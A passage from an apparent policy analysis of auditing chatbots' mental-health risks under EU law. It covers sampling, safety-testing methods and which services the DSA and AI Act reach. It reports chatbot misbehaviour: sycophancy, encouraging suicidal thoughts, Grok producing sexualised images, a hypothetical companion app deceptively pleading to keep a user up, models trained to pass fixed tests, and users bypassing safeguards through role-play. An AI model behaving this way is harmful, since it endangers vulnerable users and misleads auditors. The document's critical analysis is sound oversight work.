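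How good 71% agreement is depends on how many replies the clinicians rejected. Two clinicians who each rejected half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. If they each rejected a fifth at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be barely better than chance. The auditor should therefore ask for the full ratings, and ask whether the raters knew which model had written each reply and whether any of them had helped write the ideal replies.

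### False alarms and sample sizes

OpenAI cannot have clinicians read hundreds of millions of conversations, so it needs an automated system to find the relevant ones. It acknowledges that such a system must produce some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. The following calculation shows how much this matters, using invented error rates because OpenAI has not published its own alongside the estimates.

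Suppose that 0.15% of users are affected. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of affected users, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it correctly leaves 99% of the others alone. Among 100,000 users, the result would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Not affected | 999 | 98,851 | 99,850 |
| Total | 1,134 | 98,866 | 100,000 |

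Only 135 of the 1,134 flagged users, or 12%, are affected. The classifier is rarely wrong about any one person, but there are so many unaffected users that false alarms outnumber correct flags by about seven to one. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for an auditor to accept, because a classifier that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.85% of users.

This classifier would flag 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI could correct for that if it knew the error rates exactly, but small mistakes in them would change the estimate considerably. From the same flags, it would estimate that 0.04% of users were affected if it believed the specificity was 98.9%, and 0.26% if it believed 99.1%. To arrive at 0.15%, OpenAI must have used a much more specific classifier than the one in this example, checked the flagged cases again, or corrected the total. An auditor should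 ask which of these it did.

The auditor would also need a large sample. Suppose they want to estimate how often ChatGPT responds badly to users with suicidal intent, to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, and they expect the answer to be about 10%. The standard formula gives 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.02², or about 865 relevant conversations. If only 0.15% of users have such a conversation in a given week, the auditor would have to sample about 577,000 users at random to find that many.

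Companies can handle samples of this size. The US company Anthropic drew 4,459,238 conversations at random from 13 days in April 2025 for a study of emotional conversations with its chatbot Claude. But it labelled them automatically, and an auditor needs people to check the labels. With the classifier above, clinicians would have to read about 7,300 flagged conversations to find 865 real cases. At five minutes each, that would take about 600 hours, which the operator of a service with 185.6 million monthly users in the EU can afford.

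The flagged conversations leave out the people the classifier missed. ChatGPT may respond worst to these people, because a hint too indirect for the classifier may also be too indirect for the chatbot. In the example, they make up only about one in 6,600 unflagged users. An auditor could search more efficiently by reading the conversations the classifier scored just below its threshold, but would still miss people who gave almost no sign of distress.

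Random sampling works even less well for small languages. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, and quite possibly fewer than 577,000 of them use ChatGPT in a given week. An auditor could collect cases over several months, but OpenAI might change the model in that time. Alternatively, the auditor could test the chatbot in Estonian with simulated users.

### Later figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

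The newer figures mostly measure how ChatGPT behaves rather than how many people are in distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes tests in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, "safe-response performance" improved by 50%. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, it improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. As in October, OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

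Part of the improvement came from "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score deserves an auditor's attention because a false note that someone had planned suicide could affect how ChatGPT treats that person in later conversations. The average might reflect many minor errors or a few serious fabrications.

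OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work, but many conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. An auditor would want to compare conversations that had a reminder with similar ones without one, as TikTok did internally with its screen-time tools.

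OpenAI has also promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will address violence prevention, "other community safety issues" and how effective the safeguards are, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI has not said which figures it will include. The figure of over 200 referrals came without the number of conversations reviewed, a comparison with earlier quarters or a count of arrests. An auditor could learn very little from a suicide figure published with so little context.

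Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* reports Claude's results in Anthropic's evaluations on suicide and self-harm and on sycophancy. These results cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's, because each company writes its own test and decides what counts as a good reply. To compare chatbots, an auditor needs independent tests that are the same for every chatbot.

### Tests with simulated users

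In the simplest tests, researchers ask a chatbot one question at a time. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, after clinicians had rated how risky each question was. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that none of the three directly answered any very-high-risk question, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between these extremes, the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between levels of risk. Repeating the questions helps because a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 50 attempts might pass a single test.

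Newer tests cover whole conversations, with a language model playing the user. In VERA-MH, a safety evaluation for mental health chatbots, clinicians write the characters that the model plays. Some say openly that they are suicidal, some only hint at it, and others are not at risk, so a chatbot cannot do well by treating everyone as suicidal. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), chatbots get separate scores for noticing a sign of risk and for then asking clearly about suicide. Asking matters because when a user says he is tired of everything, a chatbot can reply kindly and still not find out what he means.

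In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of VERA-MH, six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with general-purpose chatbots, each up to 20 turns long. They used the same instructions as the automated judge. All six worked for Spring Health, a mental health company, so an auditor would ideally repeat the ratings with clinicians from elsewhere.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) applies a similar method to companion chatbots in 20-turn conversations. At every turn, an automated judge rates the user's risk on a five-level scale, from no risk to an actual suicide attempt, and records whether the chatbot recognised that risk fully, partly or not at all. It also checks for seven protective behaviours, such as encouraging contact with other people. An auditor could use this record to find the message at which the chatbot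 failed and the kind of help that was missing.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) covered more of the slow harms. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a false belief, permission to do something risky, or closeness to the chatbot. They tested each of the 30 combinations three times on nine models, which produced 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The simulated users tried to provoke unsafe replies without asking for anything plainly forbidden, and an automated judge rated from 1 to 10 how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was.

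Scores were highest, meaning worst, with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and they rose as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with an average of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Psychologically healthy simulated users who wanted the same six things received less concerning replies, so a test with average users would have missed many of the chatbots' errors.

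The researchers also took 482 conversations in which a reply had scored 7 or more, replaced that reply with a safer version and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's following replies were less concerning, and the difference was still there five turns later. An early correction can therefore have a lasting effect, at least with simulated users, so OpenAI could hardly argue that it cannot control drift in long conversations.

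Clinicians agreed with the automated judge only moderately. Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the correlation between a clinician and the judge was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician. That conclusion is fair, but clinicians often disagree with each other, so an auditor should rely on averages over many conversations rather than fail a company over one reply on which experts are divided.

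The choice of judge also affects the score. Anthropic's models had played the users and scored the replies, so the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, which was still low. But a company that switched judges between yearly assessments could appear to improve or get worse without changing its chatbot. Two of the researchers also have financial ties to Microsoft, which makes its own chatbot and funded the clinicians' ratings.

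The broadest outside test comes from Transluce, an AI research organisation, which published its results on 31 August 2026, the day the Commission designated ChatGPT. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model variants from several companies, and looked for 14 kinds of behaviour. Newer models were much better at responding to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as fiction and role-play about suicide. OpenAI says Adam Raine got around its safeguards in a similar way.

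OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how users talk to ChatGPT and Claude about their mental health, which Transluce used to make the simulations more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also helped Transluce study how their consumer apps differ from the programming interfaces that outside testers normally use. Weilnhammer and colleagues had access only to the interfaces, so their scores don't reflect the effects of the apps' own instructions, safety filters and memory. A DSA auditor can demand access to the service itself and should test the version that people in the EU use.

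OpenAI built MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed experts. The benchmark is meant to cover both emergencies and ordinary conversations, such as those about supporting a relative or coping with everyday stress. It could show whether a chatbot is too cautious, for example if it refers everyone who mentions a bad week to a crisis line.

### Checks for an audit

These methods and OpenAI's existing data would allow an auditor to carry out at least six checks on mental health.

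| What to check | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Compare OpenAI's guides with the harms in Article 34, and have outside clinicians apply them to the same conversations |
| Classifier errors | Have clinicians read flagged and unflagged conversations in several languages and age groups |
| Sampling | Draw a new sample from the logs and recalculate the published rates |
| Long conversations | Run simulated users in the consumer app, with memory on and off |
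| Model updates | Repeat the same tests after each update and find out what OpenAI did with the results |
| Crisis referrals | Follow a sample of flagged cases from the first warning sign to the last message |

A recent dispute shows why an auditor's access matters. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users under 18, on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US non-profit Common Sense Media, had tested teenagers' accounts earlier that summer and repeated the same prompts after the launch, using more than 4,000 in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that after the launch ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made, and that some protections had become worse. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, the testers talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating,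 and no parent received an alert.

OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work, because it can take hours to link the accounts and activate the alerts. According to Geo News, Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough. Outsiders cannot settle this, but an auditor could check when OpenAI activated the alerts on each account, whether its classifier flagged the messages, and what happened next.

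An auditor should also examine how OpenAI uses its results. Researchers who worked on the four-week trial of ChatGPT suggested encouraging people to take a break from very long sessions, but some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI didn't take up the idea until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The doubts about the study were reasonable, but the safeguard was easy to add and unlikely to hurt anyone. An auditor with access to internal documents could check whether the company weighed its doubts against these advantages.

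Crisis referrals are the least understood part. Besides counting how often ChatGPT displays a helpline number, OpenAI could report how many users opened the helpline link, how ChatGPT behaved in the next ten messages, and how often the same person was in crisis again within a month. It could also ask users a few days later whether they had reached someone, although the worst off might be the least likely to answer. Helplines could record how many callers say a chatbot sent them.

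Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), the Japanese version of its announcement. An auditor could measure the time between the first dangerous message and the notice, since an accurate notice may still be useless if it arrives the next morning. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, published by the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, describes a tiny OpenAI team that cannot keep up with disturbing messages.

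### A yearly audit and a monthly model

OpenAI replaces its models much faster than an auditor reports on them, so an audit of one model's behaviour could be out of date before anyone read it. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a new model, on 3 September. It published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

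But all three documents include mental health tests with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies, and the two from October also include MentalHealthBench. OpenAI can evidently repeat such tests within weeks. The auditor could therefore check whether OpenAI tested every update, kept the tests comparable, and held back any model that did worse. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have been a good case for such an audit, because OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had doubts. The auditor would also need to check smaller changes released without a system card in the same way.

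On 16 November 2026, OpenAI also announced "embedded assessments", in which Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire are to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. These organisations could find a problem between annual audits. But OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* limits each of them to a scope agreed with OpenAI, and lets OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Under the DSA, the auditor must be able to examine mental health whether or not OpenAI would have chosen the subject.

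A company can also train its model to pass a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that fixed sets of questions are especially vulnerable to this, and OpenAI has made MentalHealthBench public. When a score rises from 27% to 92% within months, as GPT-5's did on psychosis and mania, the auditor should check whether the model also does better with new people and situations. To do this, the auditor should write new characters each year, keep them secret until the test is over, and compare the results with the company's own and with a sample of real conversations. A large gap would suggest that the model had learned to pass the company's test.

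Outsiders can't judge secret tests. This was a drawback of the Commission's tests of TikTok's feed, and companies' private tests share it. The software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what its internal mental health benchmarks test (Willison (2025)). An auditor could help outsiders judge its tests by publishing the old characters once it has replaced them.

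It is harder to say what score is good enough. Partnership on AI (2026), a coalition that works on industry standards, observes that companies do not agree on how to identify suicidal thoughts or how to respond to them appropriately. The Youth AI Safety Institute sets its own threshold of 95% for its most serious tests. OpenAI deliberately makes its tests difficult, so 91% on them may correspond to a much higher rate in ordinary use. The meaning of a 95% threshold would also depend on whether the failure was omitting a helpline or helping to write a farewell letter.

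Auditors don't need a universal threshold in clear cases. If all five of five clinicians consider a reply dangerous, an auditor can reasonably conclude that OpenAI should find out how often such replies occur. OpenAI could also be required to state and justify its thresholds before it tests a model, which would at least stop it from choosing them to fit the results. But somebody has to decide how many dangerous replies are tolerable in a service that also helps many people, and an audit firm has no particular authority to do so. The Commission could set minimum levels in guidelines, preferably separate ones for each kind of failure.

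The large audit firms employ few people who could judge a conversation with a psychotic user, but the DSA lets them use subcontractors. They would not need many, since the VERA-MH study used six clinicians and Weilnhammer and colleagues used 27. The auditor should avoid the more than 170 clinicians OpenAI has recruited, because they would be assessing a system they helped build. It may be hard to find enough psychiatrists who speak Maltese or Latvian, have never worked for an AI company and have time to read several hundred conversations.

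## Character.AI, Grok and Meta AI: chatbots outside ChatGPT's designation

An auditor can demand OpenAI's data only because the Commission has designated ChatGPT, and it has designated no other chatbot in its own right. But people also confide in companion apps, assistants built into social networks and general assistants such as Google's Gemini. How far the DSA applies to these services depends on their legal category and number of users, neither of which is a good guide to how vulnerable the users are.

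### Character.AI and Replika

Character.AI is an American service where people chat with AI characters, many of them made by other users. The characters include celebrities, cartoon figures and some that present themselves as therapists or doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports that the company's chief executive put average use at 80 minutes a day, compared with 70 for Instagram and 84 for YouTube. The service had 20 million monthly users worldwide, most of them in their twenties or younger.

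Character.AI's best-known user was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself in 2024. A lawsuit alleged that a chatbot character had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Other families sued over suicides and self-harm (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company settled several cases early in 2026 (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026), so no court decided in those cases whether the chatbot had caused the harm.

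Character.AI has since stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18. In a court filing summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of US states objects that this limit works only if the company correctly identifies minors. The states add that users can get around the limit and that it doesn't cover a feature called Stories. They also say the service lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025, so it probably recorded many children as adults. By March 2025, more than 2.1 million of its 21.6 million American accounts had a declared age under 18.

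The limit is also voluntary, and the service is being sold. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Character.AI, *An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). A newly formed firm, Smirks and Pangs, won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. It will receive adult users' chat histories but no accounts of under-18s (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December. The states point out that a buyer could drop the limit on minors, which would be harder if the law required one.

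The DSA's strictest duties do not apply to Character.AI. Its number of EU users is not public, but even if all 20 million of its monthly users lived in the EU, it would have less than half the 45 million needed for designation.

Character.AI may still be an online platform, which has lighter duties. Lorente and Gardhouse base their argument about custom GPTs on Recital 14 of the DSA, which says users' information reaches "the public" if other users in general can easily access it without further action by the person who provided it, however many people actually look. A character published in Character.AI's library seems to meet this test, though one that its maker keeps private would not. The library is also too central to the service to count as a minor extra.

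As a platform, Character.AI would have to protect minors' privacy, safety and security under Article 28, avoid dark patterns and handle complaints about content. National regulators would enforce these duties. If a user published a character called "Dr Lena, licensed psychologist" and a 15-year-old talked to it every night, someone could report the false licence, and a regulator could ask how the service keeps children safe in such chats. But the company would not have to assess how the same chats affect a depressed 40-year-old man, because the duty to assess risks to well-being applies only to very large services.

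Replika, made by the US company Luka, probably has even fewer duties under the DSA. Each user shapes a companion for private use, so Replika has no comparable public library, and it is not a search engine. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, September 2025) placed chatbots in a "regulatory grey zone" under the DSA, and ChatGPT's designation has not changed that for Replika.

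Other EU laws do apply. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the companion app maker Luka €5 million for breaches that included a lack of age checks. Data protection law has no threshold of 45 million users, so it can apply to small companion apps. However, it governs whether a company may process what users confide to a chatbot, and addresses only indirectly whether the replies are good for them.

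### Grok inside X

A chatbot built into a designated platform does not need its own designation, because the platform's risk assessment must cover it as part of the service or as a related system. The Commission is testing this in its case against X over Grok, an AI chatbot from the same corporate group. X has used Grok since 2024 to let users generate text and images and to add context to posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026).

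In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok to its service. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being among those risks. The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a separate risk assessment before deploying functions with a critical impact.

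Heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* explains that the Commission had no direct means of acting against an AI system like Grok at the time, so it used Grok's connection to X. This approach works only if X's legal obligations cover Grok. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a related system. Yet none of X's three yearly risk reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

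Vergnolle wants the Commission to define "related system" so that platforms cannot leave integrated services out of their reports. That would help with chatbots generally. Her conclusion is easiest to accept when Grok answers under a public post, where its output spreads like any other content, and harder to apply to a private conversation in Grok's separate app, which someone can use without opening X.

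The case may therefore settle less about mental health than the Commission's list of risks suggests. The people most obviously harmed are those in the pictures, many of whom may never have used Grok. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself on X has suffered a harm the DSA was designed for, because other people can see the image. The Commission could fine X over such images without deciding how the DSA applies to a user who tells Grok every night that he has no reason to live.

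The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening it, and is not known to have issued preliminary findings. Vergnolle asks what the DSA can achieve against more contested harms if it fails here, where the content is most clearly illegal. The delay is discouraging, though ten months is short compared with the Commission's other cases.

### Meta AI and WhatsApp

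Meta offers its assistant, Meta AI, inside Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. Instagram and Facebook are designated as a whole, so the reasoning in the Grok case would require Meta to assess how the assistant affects its users there. A teenager might tell Meta AI on Instagram that she hates her body and then go back to a feed of fitness videos. Meta should examine the reply, the feed, and whether the conversation changes what the feed shows her next.

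WhatsApp's designation is narrower. The Commission designated it on 26 January 2026 because of Channels, a feature for sending updates to a broad audience. Channels averaged 51.7 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to Reuters' *EU to make WhatsApp more responsible for tackling harmful content* (2026). Agence Europe's *WhatsApp named 26th Very Large Online Platform by DSA* reports that the Commission ran a technical check before deciding, to separate these users from people who only send private messages.

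The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) calls WhatsApp a "hybrid service" and excludes its private messaging, which it describes as messages and calls to "other users". A conversation with Meta AI looks like a private message, but Meta AI is not another user. Private messaging is excluded because people's correspondence is not a publication, and that reason hardly fits a company's own chatbot. But the conversation also has nothing to do with WhatsApp's Channels feature, so it would be a stretch to call Meta AI a related system of Channels.

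Meta AI in WhatsApp therefore probably falls outside the risk assessment unless the Commission takes a broader view. A teenager could send the same message to Meta AI on WhatsApp and Instagram, and only the Instagram conversation would clearly be covered. Meta could avoid this inconsistency by assessing the assistant once for all its apps, which would also be less work than treating them separately.

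The Commission also called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", but its public statement did not exclude any part of it. This slightly strengthens the case for including ChatGPT's ordinary conversations, since the Commission did name an exclusion for WhatsApp.

Meta has also let people share their conversations with its chatbot publicly, and Lorente and Gardhouse say this arguably makes the chatbot itself an online platform. But this argument would cover only the conversations people publish, and someone thinking about suicide is more likely to keep theirs private.

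### Gemini, Claude and Perplexity

Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and the AI search service Perplexity can all search the web and write an answer from what they find. The Commission based ChatGPT's designation on this function, but none of the three was on its list of very large services in November 2026. The Verfassungsblog article that argued for ChatGPT's designation extended the argument to chatbots in general and named Gemini as another example. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* also treats the August designations as a sign that the Commission will apply the DSA to new kinds of service. Olaizola Rosenblat advises other companies to check feature by feature what service they run instead of relying on its label.

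If these assistants are search engines, their providers must publish EU user figures as OpenAI does, and those figures will depend heavily on which users they count. OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT's search feature, but Lorente and Gardhouse would count all ChatGPT users because the system determines when to run a search. They cite a figure of 46% for the share of queries that trigger one.

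The counting method could determine whether an assistant near the threshold is designated. Suppose 60 million people in the EU use an assistant each month, and it searches the web for 40 million of them. OpenAI's method would count only those 40 million, so the assistant would escape designation, while counting all 60 million would put it well above the threshold. Under OpenAI's method, a company could also lower its count by making the assistant search less often, which would not help users in distress.

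Google's position is unusual because Google Search is already designated as a very large service. Someone who types "I can't go on" into Google Search and reads the AI-written summary above the results is using that designated service. The Gemini app falls outside the designation unless it counts as a related system of Google Search. Google's 2026 risk report mentions unhealthy relationships with chatbots, so the company has at least begun to consider the problem.

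### Reach, intensity and vulnerability

The DSA is strictest with the largest services because of their impact on society (Euronews, 2025). The total amount of harm depends partly on reach. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional reliance. If that rate held for ChatGPT's 185.6 million monthly search users in the EU, about 278,000 people would be affected. A companion app with two million EU users would affect as many only if the rate were 14%.

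A threshold also spares small companies large costs. The Verfassungsblog article cites estimates of $150 million and €260 million a year for one large platform to comply. Even the lower figure is more than four times what the winning bidder offered for Character.AI's whole platform. A small app would presumably pay much less than a large platform, but the cost of the full set of duties could still force it to close, and some of its users might move to a worse app.

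But the number of users is a poor measure of how dangerous a chatbot is to each of them. On a social network, size adds to the danger because more people can share a cruel post. A chatbot's harmful reply to a suicidal girl is as dangerous on an app with 50,000 users as on one with 50 million. Even Article 28 of the DSA does not apply to platforms with fewer than 50 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

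One alternative would be to designate services by total time spent rather than number of users. Three million people who each spend 80 minutes a day with a companion app add up to 240 million minutes, slightly more than the 225 million minutes from 45 million people who each spend five minutes on another service. Such a rule would cover companion apps, but also services for writing novels or practising Spanish.

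Vulnerability is a more relevant trigger for the duties, but it is harder to apply. A company would have to identify its depressed or delusional users before anyone knew whether the duties applied, and a company that never looked could say it had none. Age is simpler to define, but Character.AI's records show how unreliable declared ages can be.

The purpose of a service is easier to check. A regulator can see from an app's advertising and design that its maker offers it as a friend or partner, and some companion chatbot laws use this to decide which apps they cover. This approach would miss general assistants that people turn into companions, but the user threshold can cover the biggest of those. It would probably be best to keep the threshold for audits and researcher access, and to require makers of companion apps of any size to test how their apps respond to users in crisis. The DSA does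 not currently provide for this.

The table shows which duties are likely to apply under the current rules. "Full duties" means risk assessment, mitigation, audits and researcher access.

| Service | Position under the DSA | Full duties | Protection of minors, Article 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Designated search engine | Yes, probably including chats without a search | Only for public custom GPTs, if they form a platform |
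| Grok in X | Part of a designated platform, or a related system | Yes, through X | Yes, through X |
| Meta AI in Instagram and Facebook | Inside designated platforms | Yes, through Meta's assessments | Yes, through the platforms |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Designation based on Channels | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Character.AI | Probably a platform, below the threshold | No | Probably, unless exempt as a small company |
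| Replika | Probably neither a platform nor a search engine | No | No |
| Gemini app, Claude, Perplexity | Arguably search engines, not designated | No | Probably not |

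## The AI Act, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act

The DSA's full duties don't reach Replika or Character.AI, and it is uncertain whether they cover ChatGPT conversations that don't use web search. Other EU rules could close these gaps. The AI Act (2024) is already law and sets no minimum number of users. The Commission proposed two more laws in 2026, the KIDS Act on 17 September and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. Neither is binding yet, and the European Parliament and the member states may still change them before adopting them. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted in May that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions, and the law in force still doesn't include one.

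### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, and two of the bans could apply to chatbots. The first bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. The second bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires no manipulative technique, but it has the same threshold of significant harm.

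Suppose a woman says goodnight to her companion app at one in the morning, and it replies that it is frightened of being alone. She keeps chatting until three. This happens most nights, and after some months she loses her job for repeatedly arriving late. The app's claim to be frightened is deceptive, and losing a job is arguably significant harm, so the first ban might apply. A regulator would still have to show that the app's pleas kept her up, rather than insomnia or an interesting conversation. If the only effect were that she saw her friends a little less, the harm would probably fall below the threshold, although according to the Act's recitals, harm can accumulate over time.

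The second ban clearly protects children, and it may protect a man with long-term severe depression, which can count as a disability. It is less clear whether the ban protects someone whose partner has just left. Its list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness, the one that users of companion apps are most likely to have.

*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC and a law clinic at the French university Sciences Po, tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It concludes that Article 5 of the AI Act is of limited use against companion apps, partly because it is unclear which practices count as manipulative or deceptive.

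The bans suit deliberate tricks, such as a scripted plea whenever a user tries to leave. They suit the GPT-4o update of April 2025 much less well, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have intended the flattery and withdrew the update within days. Enforcement also starts only once someone suspects a breach. Article 5 requires no risk assessment, audit or public report, whereas Article 34 of the DSA requires a company to look for foreseeable harm before anyone complains. The AI Act's maximum fine is higher than the DSA's, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is greater.

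The Act's other rules for AI systems add little. Since August 2026 companies have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, but people can become attached to a chatbot they know is an AI, as the users who mourned GPT-4o did. Stricter rules apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Companionship is not on the list, though a voice mode that infers emotions from how a user sounds might be.

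Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They also postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as some toys, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They did not postpone the two bans or the duties for the most capable models.

### Duties for the most capable models

The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but more narrowly than the DSA. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and it must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models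 secure. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

This definition fits mental health harm poorly, because a chatbot does not need advanced capabilities to flatter users or tell them it misses them. A companion app could run on a model far below the threshold and still make its users dependent on it.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation here concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers, rather than harm to users' mental health. The code mentions public mental health only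 as an example of other risks providers should consider. OpenAI therefore has to consider mental health when it lists its systemic risks, but it could decide to leave it off the list.

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, models embedded in a very large platform or search engine are subject to the DSA's risk management, and their providers are presumed to have met the AI Act's corresponding duties unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Article 34 of the DSA expressly covers well-being, so the AI Act mostly leaves ChatGPT's mental health risks to the DSA.

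The recital also weakens one reason OpenAI might have for reading its designation narrowly. If plain chat fell outside the DSA, its risks would be "not covered" by the DSA, and OpenAI could no longer rely on the presumption for them. But a recital only helps interpret a law and creates no duties of its own. The risks would also still have to meet the AI Act's narrow definition.

### What the KIDS Act would require of chatbots

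"KIDS Act" stands for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy", according to the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. The proposal covers social networks, video platforms, games, app stores and chatbots. It followed a July 2026 report by an expert panel on child safety online. Virkkunen said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

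Article 14 contains the main rules for "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use. Roeingh (2026) writes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that both dedicated companion apps and general assistants can fall within these definitions. He finds the boundary between the two categories hard to predict, but thinks it matters little legally because the same duties apply to both. This is an advantage over the DSA, because a regulator would not have to decide whether ChatGPT was acting as a search engine when a 14-year-old told it that nobody liked her.

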